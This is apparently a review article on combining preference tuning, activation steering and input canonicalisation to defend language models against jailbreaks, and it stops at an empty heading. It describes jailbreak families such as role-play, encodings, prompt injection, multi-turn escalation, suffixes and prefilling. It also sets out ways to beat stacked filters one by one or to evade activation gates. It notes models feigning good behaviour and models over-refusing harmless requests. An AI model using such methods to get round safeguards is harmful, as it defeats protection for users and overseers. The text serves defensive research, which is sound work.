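# Layered defences against jailbreaks of language models: preference tuning, activation steering and input canonicalisation combined

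## Jailbreaks and the three places where a defence can act

Chatbots built on large language models will attempt almost any request that a user can put into words, but their developers train them to refuse some, such as requests for help with making weapons or committing fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a whole conversation, built to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes jailbreaks among attacks by the system's own user, who may need no access beyond the ability to send it messages.

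Developers and researchers have proposed defences at nearly every point of the system, and three of these act in different places. Preference tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, by training it on pairs of answers so that it favours the preferred one. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the model's internal state while it runs. Input canonicalisation rewrites incoming text into one standard form, so that a disguised spelling looks the same as a plain one. A published stack called TRYLOCK combines all three so that each might catch attacks the others miss. But the layers might also duplicate or interfere with one another, and any of them can make a model refuse harmless requests.

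### Families of jailbreak

NIST sorts handwritten jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. Some exploit a conflict in training, which rewards a model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful requests. The attacker writes an instruction that the model can follow only by not refusing. In the best-known case, role-play, the attacker asks the model to speak as a character who would never refuse.

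Other jailbreaks exploit the fact that safety training covers a much narrower range of text than general training, in which a model learns to read many languages, ciphers and odd spellings. The model may understand a request in Morse code, Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits) or a rarely used language without having learned to refuse it in that form. Canonicalisation mainly targets these jailbreaks.

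Injected instructions work because a model receives its operator's instructions and everyone else's text through the same channel. A user can write text that overrides the operator's instructions. A third party can also plant instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads, and then the user is often the victim.

Multi-turn escalation spreads a harmful request over a conversation, so no single message has to look harmful. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how early messages establish a harmless context and get the model to accept assumptions that only later serve the harmful goal.

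An optimised suffix is a string of tokens, often gibberish, that a search program has found to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The search usually needs access to some model's weights, but NIST notes that the resulting strings can also work on other models, including closed ones. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to cover work up to 2026, adds newer families, including attacks by autonomous AI agents and attacks on a model's written reasoning.

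### One request, from text to answer

Suppose a user types a question. The server wraps it in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn begins and ends, and a tokeniser cuts the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) sets out what happens next. The model turns each token into a vector, and this is the starting value of that token's residual stream. The stream then passes through a stack of model layers, each of which computes two contributions and adds them:

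xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + aₗ + mₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream as it enters model layer l. The term aₗ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and mₗ comes from the multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) likens the stream to a shared communication channel that every component reads from and adds to. After the last model layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The system picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

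Canonicalisation acts before the tokeniser. It might undo an encoding or replace look-alike characters, and the model then receives only the rewritten text.

Steering acts in the middle. At one or more model layers, the operator adds a further term:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + aₗ + mₗ + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. This intervention is easy to make because the stream is already a running sum. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) relies on the same property to isolate and intervene on single components.

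Preference tuning acts before any request arrives. It changes the weights in the attention and perceptron blocks, which can change aₗ and mₗ for every later request, including harmless ones.

The three defences interact even though they act in different places. Canonicalising the input changes its tokens, so the steering vector is added to a different internal state. Preference tuning changes the weights, which alters how the same vector affects later layers, so a vector computed on the old model may fit the new one badly. Whether these interactions do damage in practice has to be tested by experiment.

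### Counting successes and refusals

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts that draw a harmful answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Both rates depend heavily on how the experimenter counts harmful answers and refusals.

If a model complies with a harmful prompt with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the example of p = 1% and 90 tries, where the chance is about 60% with no change in the model. They also sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, an old open model. With one try per request, none of their three judges recorded a success. With 100 tries at an ordinary randomness setting, their model judge recorded a success for half of the requests.

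Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, list three versions of ASR in the literature: the average over all tries, the share of harmful goals reached in at least one try, and the share reached by at least one variant of the attack. They combine the last two under a fixed query budget. The budget can greatly affect ASR. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the limit on one multi-turn attack on GPT-4o from 50 exchanges to ten and barred it from restarting, its ASR fell from 64.8% to 30.8%.

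A person or a program then has to judge the answers. The simplest method is pattern matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if the answer is useless. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong, and measured an ASR of 96.0% by pattern matching. The ASR was 2.7% under a model judge that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the target models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

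Model judges do better, but their accuracy varies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The best, JADES, splits the harmful request into sub-questions and scores each one. On the first set, it agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did much worse on the second set, which contained no outright refusals. More than a third of the successes it reported were failures according to the human labels. Human labels are imperfect because annotators disagree about partial answers, but they are the best reference available.

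False positives matter most when a defence is strong. If JADES's 5.8% false-positive rate carried over, a defence that stopped every attack would show an ASR of nearly 6%. The true floor is probably lower, because a plain refusal is easier to recognise than the mixed answers in that test set. Still, a gap of two or three points between two good defences means little unless someone has checked the judge. Stricter judging can also change results much more than this. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree before counting a success, one attack's ASR on GPT-4o dropped from 86.8% to 17.6%.

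Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that look risky. XSTest, a common test set, includes a question about how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes Llama 2 declining to answer because it could not help to harm a living being. The over-refusal rate depends on the test set as well as the model, so a rate reported without its test set means almost nothing. In the paper's audit, the Indian model Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, another such set, but only 1.56% of those in XSTest. Teuken-7B, a European model, showed the opposite pattern, refusing 4.62% on OR-Bench and 11.11% on XSTest.

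Judging a refusal is a different task from judging harm. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening words of an answer with stock refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measures over-refusal with pattern matching and attack success rate (ASR) with a guard model, which classifies harmful content. In that paper's tests, the guard model usually gave lower over-refusal figures than pattern matching for fine-tuned models. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that pattern matching counts helpful answers as refusals when they open with a disclaimer, while small models used as judges miss indirect refusals. That check used only ten prompts, but both errors are plausible.

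Al Hasan and Biswas had two large models from different families judge the same answers with the same instructions. The two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their rates of harmful compliance, the share of toxic prompts that drew an unsafe answer, correlated at only 0.356. Over-refusal is therefore the more dependable measure, provided that the test set and the type of judge stay the same.

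Across the 21 models in that audit, over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032), so neither rate can substitute for the other. This comparison between models does not show how the two rates change when an operator tightens the defences on a single model.

### Vetoes and modifications

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea of layering defences from safety-critical fields, where it is called defence in depth or the Swiss cheese model. Each barrier is like a slice with holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. Anthropic and OpenAI used layered defences to guard Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. An extra layer adds less protection if it fails on the same prompts as the others, and NIST warns that detectors built from language models may fail together with the models they monitor.

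The Swiss cheese picture of layered defences fits filters well. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a guardrail as a check that returns either "allow" or "block" for a prompt, an answer or the model's internal features. A jailbreak succeeds only if the check returns "allow" and the model produces a harmful answer. Adding a filter to an otherwise unchanged system therefore cannot increase the number of successes from the same attacks, nor can it reduce the number of harmless requests refused.

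Preference tuning, steering and canonicalisation change how the system computes its answer, but none of them can block that answer, whatever it contains. Even gated steering, which uses a classifier or the model's own activations to estimate how risky a request is, normally uses that estimate only to set the steering strength. Adding another defence layer to this arrangement is not guaranteed to lower the ASR. A canonicaliser could decode a request that the model would otherwise have failed to understand, and the model might then answer it. A steering vector could push a well-tuned model out of the state in which it would have refused.

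The order of defences also matters. Luo and Han applied the same two input modifications in both orders and measured average ASR reductions of 21.9% and 30.5%. Filters, by contrast, block the same requests in any order, as long as they all check the same text. Luo and Han's scheme has six stages at which a defence can act. It would put preference tuning under training, canonicalisation under input modification and steering under inference. Of these three stages, they tested only input modification.

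### What the attacker can see and change

A success rate always depends on the assumed attacker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a threat model in three parts: a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the attacker's conditions, such as access and resources. The judge only approximates the criterion, and the list of test prompts only approximates the distribution. If two studies assume different threat models, their success rates may both be accurate but not comparable.

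How well the three defences work depends most on the attacker's access. An attacker who works through an interface can send prompts and read answers, and sometimes can also see token probabilities or adjust the randomness of the output. An attacker who holds the weights can compute gradients, inspect the residual stream and retrain the model. Canonicalisation and steering normally run in the operator's own serving code, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. The effects of preference tuning are stored in the weights, but an attacker can fine-tune the model to remove refusal behaviour, which NIST lists as an attack in its own right. Combining all three defences therefore mainly protects models that stay on the operator's servers.

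The other question is whether the attacker adapts. Many tests use a fixed set of existing attacks, usually devised against undefended models. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. Against a canonicaliser, for instance, the attacker would look for a disguise that it fails to undo. Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at specific defences. McKenzie and colleagues likewise warn that few attacks target layered systems, so tests with existing attacks could overestimate how robust these systems are. An adaptive attacker can still use the old attacks, so the success rate on a fixed set is a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve.

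## Theory: when stacked defences multiply protection and when they fail together

The usual case for stacking defences rests on multiplication, which is easiest to follow for filters that can only allow or block. Suppose filters A and B check the same prompt and either can block it. A harmful prompt gets through only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

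How much protection any two stacked filters give depends on how often they miss the same prompts. Suppose filter A misses 20% of harmful prompts and filter B misses 10%. If their misses are independent, B also misses 10% of the prompts that A missed, so 2% of harmful prompts get through. But B may do worse on the prompts that A missed. If it misses 40% of them, 8% of harmful prompts get through, four times as many, even though each filter's overall miss rate is unchanged.

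Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the same quantity with a correlation term:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is zero if they are independent. In the example, the square root is 0.12, so a correlation of 0.5 adds six percentage points to the 2%. The correlation can be at most 0.67. At that point A misses every prompt that B misses, so 10% get through, the same as with B alone.

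Correlated filters can still be worth combining. Adding B to A cuts the miss rate from 20% to 8%, though adding A to B cuts it only from 10% to 8%. A would work better with a third filter that missed 15% of harmful prompts, independently of A, than with B. The third filter would miss more prompts than B on its own, but combined with A it would miss only 3%.

False refusals accumulate because a harmless request has to pass both filters. If A refuses 3% of harmless requests and B refuses 4%, the pair refuses 4% when B refuses everything that A does, 7% when their refusals never overlap, and 6.9% when their errors are independent. An operator therefore wants filters that wrongly refuse the same harmless requests but miss different attacks.

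### Why misses coincide

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) applied this kind of reasoning from reliability engineering to layers of defence in computer security. Misses can coincide simply because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose a tenth of attacks are hard, and two unrelated detectors each miss 80% of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each detector misses 8% of all attacks, so multiplying these rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.64%. The true rate is 6.4%, ten times higher, even though the detectors err independently within the hard group.

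*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested filters that check the actions an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database, and measured how often two filters missed the same action. One filter was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. Of 560 actions that called for a block, the rules missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% predicted by multiplying their miss rates. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, multiplication predicts 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, so the second judge missed about half of what the first had missed. Using a second judge from a different vendor hardly helped.

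A filter's accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to a stack. When Yang counted referrals to a human as misses, the rules and a fourth judge had similar miss rates, 13.9% and 13.3%. Across four panels of three judges, however, the rules caught 86 of the actions that the panels had missed, while the fourth judge caught 22. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate to 11.1% but caught no more of the actions that the panels had missed.

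These results favour mixing different kinds of filter, with some reservations. Yang's data were too sparse to establish that the rules and the judges err independently. The rules also missed 52.9% of a set of actions they were not written for, and a filter that misses half of what it checks adds little protection even if its errors are independent. Yang did not test an adaptive attacker.

It is also unclear why the judges failed together. Shared difficulty accounted for 31.8% to 61.8% of their excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and defined a miss. The rest may or may not come from something the judges have in common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, which would make this problem worse over time.

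### Shared failure conditions

The same question arises for safety techniques that are not filters. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

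Safety engineers have a formula for cases in between. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, separates the chance that a common cause defeats both of two barriers from the chance that they fail independently:

P(both fail) = q꜀ + (1 − q꜀)q₁q₂

Here q꜀ is the probability of the common cause, and q₁ and q₂ are the failure rates without it. Even a small q꜀ can account for most of the joint failure rate. If one attack in a thousand exploits a weakness common to all ten of Dung and Mai's techniques, the joint failure rate is about one in a thousand, and adding ten more techniques with the same weakness would not lower it.

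Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Two of the techniques are related to defences in this stack. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human preferences, and representation engineering is the family that includes activation steering. Dung and Mai judge RLHF vulnerable to five of the conditions and representation engineering to two of those five. One is that a model learns early in training to feign good behaviour, and the other is that it generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways. On this analysis, steering might hold in three conditions where RLHF fails, but RLHF would not protect against either condition where steering fails.

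This is weak evidence about jailbreaks, because Dung and Mai focus mainly on catastrophic failures of highly capable systems, do not consider canonicalisation, and call their analysis exploratory. Two techniques that are vulnerable under the same condition can also fail on different prompts. The point about generalisation does apply to jailbreaks, because many of them use kinds of text that safety training did not cover. A steering vector computed from ordinary prompts might fail on the same text.

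Alotaibi and Ahmed come closest to testing the question on jailbreak defences. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a weakly safety-trained open model, and attacked each one separately with the same 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included a guard model and two probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's activations. The guard model blocked almost everything. Among the other safeguards, pairwise correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646.

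The baseline for those correlations is 0.620, the correlation between two independent runs of the attack on the model with no safeguards. Most of the association arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. Adjusting for this removed 71% of it on Vicuna, but only 34% on the more strongly trained Llama 2. The safeguards therefore did not fail independently, but the experiment gives no good reason to attribute this to weaknesses shared by particular pairs.

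The evidence for a shared weakness inside the model is stronger. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, examined the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They found that six different jailbreaks all weakened the activation along this direction, by up to 83%. Removing the direction sharply raised the ASR on four models. If preference tuning strengthens refusal along this direction and steering also pushes activations along it, both defences depend on the same feature. They would not necessarily fail together, because steering might restore the activation that the jailbreak suppressed.

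Coalson and Hong addressed this by building redundancy into the weights. They repeatedly found a refusal direction, removed it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. On average, models trained this way had an ASR of 1.6% across the six attacks and complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts. This suggests that training can reduce dependence on a single feature, at least for the attacks they tried.

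### Repeated tries

The arithmetic so far assumes one try per request. If each independent try has a 2% chance of getting past the whole stack, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. At 20% per try, an attacker would have similar odds after five tries. Cutting the rate tenfold therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many tries, which may or may not deter an automated attack.

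This calculation assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed. An average of 2% could also mean that 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, in which case 50 tries achieve no more than one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the range between these extremes. They assume that success probabilities vary across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. For large K, the share of requests that succeed within K tries is then approximately:

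ASR after K tries ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × K⁻ᵃ

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The parameter a controls how quickly extra tries raise the share of requests that succeed, and a small value means that many requests almost never succeed. With a = 0.1 and b = 4.9, the average success rate is still 2% per try, but about 22% of requests succeed within 50 tries, compared with 64% if every request had the same 2% chance per try.

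The model predicted real results fairly well. Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues estimated the ASR after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one-try rankings can reverse with more tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text had a lower ASR than ADV-LLM at first but a higher one by 15 tries. Nguyen and colleagues also saw two attacks swap ranks when they varied the number and arrangement of attempts. A defence that completely blocks some requests therefore protects better against a persistent attacker than one that makes every request slightly harder, even if their one-try ASRs are equal.

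The defences also differ in whether repeating the same prompt helps the attacker. A deterministic filter or canonicaliser treats the same text the same way every time, so the attacker must change the prompt to get a different result. A model that samples its answers at random gives the attacker a new chance with each try, and preference tuning and steering usually reduce that chance without eliminating it. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would succeed just under 7% of the time.

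### Whether an attacker must beat every defence layer at once

When stacked filters check the same text, the final prompt must pass them all, but an attacker may be able to search for it by beating the filters one at a time. Suppose each of two independent filters lets 1% of random variants through. An attacker who only learns whether the whole prompt succeeded needs about 10,000 tries on average. An attacker who can see which filter blocked the prompt, get past each filter separately and combine the two solutions needs about 200. McKenzie and colleagues built an attack that breaks a pipeline's stages in sequence. An operator can make this harder by not revealing which filter blocked a request.

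An attacker can also choose a jailbreak that some defences do not affect. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a filter that looks for improbable text blocked all 100 prompts with a gibberish suffix but none of the 100 that their search program had assembled from fluent sentences. On a larger set of 800 fluent attack prompts, four of the seven safeguards left the model's answer unchanged at least 770 times. Against this attacker, the stack of seven worked much like a stack of three. Canonicalisation has the same limitation, because a role-play request in plain English is already in standard form, so the attacker has to beat only the tuned and steered model.

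### Three defences in one computation

The multiplication formula applies only when each defence separately blocks or misses an attack. Preference tuning, steering and canonicalisation do not separately block attacks, and the probability of a harmful answer depends on all three together. Testing each defence alone gives three other probabilities, and there is no general formula for calculating the combined probability from them.

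A toy model shows how much the ASR of combined defences can differ from the prediction made by multiplying their separate reductions. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal refusal score is above zero, and its scores on attack prompts follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so half the attacks succeed. If preference tuning and steering each raise every score by 1 when used alone, each cuts the ASR to 16%. Multiplying the two reductions predicts an ASR of 5% for the combination. If the shifts add up, the ASR is actually 2.3%. But if the steering vector fits the tuned model badly and lowers the tuned model's scores by 0.5, the ASR is 31%, about twice the rate with tuning alone. Real models have no such single refusal score, so only an experiment can show which case applies.

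Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack gives some evidence that such interactions occur. One of its seven defences is a system prompt that encourages refusal, and another runs several randomly altered copies of the user's prompt and takes a vote. Both change how the model answers. On the 100 harmless requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set of harmful and harmless requests, the seven defences tested one at a time refused 60 between them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no defence had refused alone. A stack of pure filters could not do this, because it refuses only what at least one filter refuses. Neither of the two defences that change the model's answers is a canonicaliser or a steering vector, but the same problem could arise in any stack that both rewrites the input and pushes the model towards refusal.

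The results for attacks are harder to interpret. Without the guard model, the other six members together let 57% of attacks through. The researchers had predicted 47% by counting the requests on which the attack beat every member separately. Part of this gap is probably an artefact, because the prediction counts a request only if six separate randomised searches all succeed, whereas one successful search is enough against the assembled stack. A pair of filters that blocked almost none of these attacks showed a similar gap, 72% against a predicted 65%, although they had little chance to interact. The false-refusal result avoids this problem because the harmless requests involved no search.

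### Gates that classify an attack as harmless

Gated steering reintroduces a decision, because the gate first has to judge the input. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, makes an argument about gates that compare the model's activations with a reference for harmless inputs. The reference R might be a cone or a subspace in the space of activations. The gate measures how closely the current activation h matches R, and it triggers steering only if the match falls below a threshold τ:

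steer if align(h, R) < τ

If an attacker finds a prompt whose activation matches R closely enough, the gate does not trigger, so the steering never acts. Rechecking at every generated token does not help if the activations keep matching. Mitra concludes that any such gate at a single model layer is "structurally blind" to these attacks.

Logically, this argument adds little to its premise, since any detector misses the inputs that it classifies as harmless. It is informative only if attackers can find prompts that match the harmless reference and still draw a harmful answer. Mitra's evidence that they can came from experiments on prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. In November 2026, Mitra wrote in a note added to the paper that errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported, including those on prefilling. The paper's measurements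 are therefore not evidence for the argument or for the defence that Mitra proposed.

The note's conditional statement does not depend on the experiments, but its proof sketch relies on them for the claim that prefilling produces activations of the required kind. The note is therefore only partly right that its argument does not depend on the experiments. The sketch also includes a case in which the defence intervenes but pushes the activation in the wrong direction. The argument about a gate that never triggers does not cover this case, which would be a failure of the steering.

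Alotaibi and Ahmed provide independent evidence that such prompts exist for a similar detector. One of their probes, on a middle layer of Vicuna, blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 30 of the 800 fluent attack prompts, even though 700 of these came from searches aimed at other safeguards or at the undefended model. On Llama 2, the same type of probe blocked 49% of fluent prompts optimised against it, so the weakness varies by model. Mitra's argument does not show how hard such prompts are to find, and it does not rule out gates that combine several model layers or check the answer itself.

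A gate's misses also limit what the defence behind it can achieve:

ASR = P(cleared) × ASR of cleared prompts without the defence + P(flagged) × ASR of flagged prompts with it

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a gate that classified the text of each prompt and applied the defence only to those it flagged. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the gate let 116 of 300 through to the model undefended. If those requests succeed as often as the others, even a perfect defence behind the gate would leave 39% of the original attack success rate. They may succeed more often, because a request worded innocently enough to pass the classifier may also get past the model's refusal training. The designers had added the gate to spare harmless requests the drawbacks of the defence, but after this result they removed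 it and applied the defence to every request.

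## Preference tuning: how it works and what it achieves alone

Developers usually teach a model to refuse in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate sample answers, some of them refusals. The second stage is preference tuning. In RLHF, a separate reward model scores the language model's answers during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which TRYLOCK uses, trains directly on pairs of answers, without a reward model.

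### From an answer pair to a training step

Each training example has a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. In safety training, x is usually a harmful request, y⁺ a refusal and y⁻ a harmful answer. The developer makes two copies of the SFT model. Training changes one copy, π, and leaves the other, the reference model π₀, frozen.

The DPO loss comes from the objective behind RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from the reference model. A number β sets the penalty for drifting. The best model under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, write it:

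r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the rescaling factor, which depends only on the prompt. DPO assumes that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Z(x) cancels in the subtraction, so the loss for one pair needs only the probabilities that the two models assign to the two answers:

m = β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

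loss = −log σ(m)

The margin m measures how much more strongly the tuned model favours the preferred answer than the reference model does. It starts at zero because the two copies are identical. Each gradient step then moves the weights in this direction:

β × σ(−m) × [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

The bracket pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor σ(−m) starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows, so the model learns less and less from a pair it already ranks correctly.

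A smaller β lets the model move further before this happens. For σ(−m) to fall to a tenth of its starting value, the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one must rise 361-fold at β = 0.5, and about six trillion-fold at β = 0.1. Even the larger rise requires only a small change per token, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Cutting the probability of every token in a 300-token rejected answer by about 9% would be enough.

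The table works one pair through with β = 0.1, using unrealistically high probabilities to keep the numbers readable.

| | Refusal (preferred) | Harmful answer (rejected) | All other answers | Margin m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Tuned, refusal more likely | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.555 |
| Tuned, refusal less likely | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.39 | 0.517 |

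The model in the last row has the lowest loss, even though training halved the probability of the refusal. The loss depends only on the margin, and the harmful answer's probability fell much further.

### When training makes refusals less likely

Researchers use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the margin between the preferred and rejected answers grows while the preferred answer becomes less likely. It can happen because both answers depend on the same weights, so an update that lowers the likelihood of one can also lower that of the other. Yang and colleagues checked this on Llama 3-8B with UltraFeedback, a general set of preference pairs. For 71.4% of the pairs, the gradients of the two answers pointed in broadly the same direction, so making the rejected answer less likely would also make the preferred one less likely. In many of the pairs the two answers are nearly identical,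 and in one pair both are "Female."

Their remedy multiplies the rejected answer's term in the margin by a number slightly below one. This keeps the preferred answer more likely but shrinks the margin. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), an alternative to DPO described in *Suan* (2026), stops the margin from growing without limit, but Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) still observed similar displacement with IPO in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

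When tuning makes a preferred refusal less likely, the effect on safety depends on which answers become more likely instead. If they are refusals with different wording, no harm is done, but they can also be answers with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

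The same thing happened with full refusals. Razin and colleagues used DPO solely to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, with pairs made from each model's own answers. Refusal rates fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so the training made one refusal less likely in favour of a very similar one, and the models complied more often.

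To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues added up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each answer, giving H⁺ and H⁻, and computed a similarity score:

score = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A high score predicts more displacement. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the preferred answer, also raised the refusal rate, but by less. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) gives another reason to combine SFT and DPO, because it found that SFT alone improved safety only a little, while DPO alone improved it but made the text worse.

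### Unfamiliar phrasing

Safety training covers only a narrow range of text, and the DPO loss does not directly control how the model behaves outside that range. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, measured one form of this problem by grouping test requests by type of harm. After standard DPO, models gave harmful answers to 16.5% of requests in categories that were common in the training data, and to 29.7% in categories that each made up less than 5% of it. Limited coverage does not explain all of these failures, because the rate for illegal activity, one of the most common categories, was still 21.6%.

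A jailbreak might work because the model fails to detect that a disguised request is harmful, or because it detects the harm and complies anyway. Liu, He and colleagues presented evidence for the second explanation in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). They trained small classifiers on the activations at each layer of several open models. The classifiers separated harmful from harmless prompts with up to 99% accuracy, and signs of harmful content often persisted in the middle layers even when the model complied. In Qwen2.5-7B, rewording a harmful request shifted the activations moderately from the start, but they diverged most sharply from those of the refused version in the last few layers.

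This evidence is limited because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a classifier can detect a feature that the model does not use to choose its answer. The classifiers may also have learned to detect the topic as much as the intent, because Liu and colleagues trained them on descriptions of sexual images and of ordinary home scenes.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Align in Depth*, found that disguising a request can weaken a model's recognition of harm. They applied the same two disguises to harmful requests and to harmless rewrites of them, then trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart from Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations at the end of each prompt. Accuracy was nearly perfect for plain requests but only about 80% for disguised ones. Both kinds of failure probably occur, and they call for different additions to preference tuning. Canonicalisation could help where an odd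 spelling or encoding keeps the model from detecting the harm. Where the model detects the harm but does not refuse, steering might strengthen the link between detection and refusal.

### The first few tokens

Another weakness is that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found this by comparing safety-trained models with their base models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

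Those openings account for much of the models' safety. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests, but to 2.1% when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead started the safety-trained models' answers with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the ASR rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

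Qi and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the training. People who write sample answers do not normally start to explain a crime and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice recovering from one. This helps explain why optimised suffixes and repeated sampling work, since both can get the model past its usual opening refusal.

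Later work suggests that the information needed to refuse is still available deep into a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting, partway through an answer, the marker that normally opens the model's turn. Activations at that marker clearly separated harmful from harmless content, and did so more clearly as the answer grew longer. Activations at ordinary answer tokens gave a much weaker signal, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the longer a harmful answer continues, the harder it is to distinguish from a harmless one using ordinary tokens.

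### Training that reaches deeper

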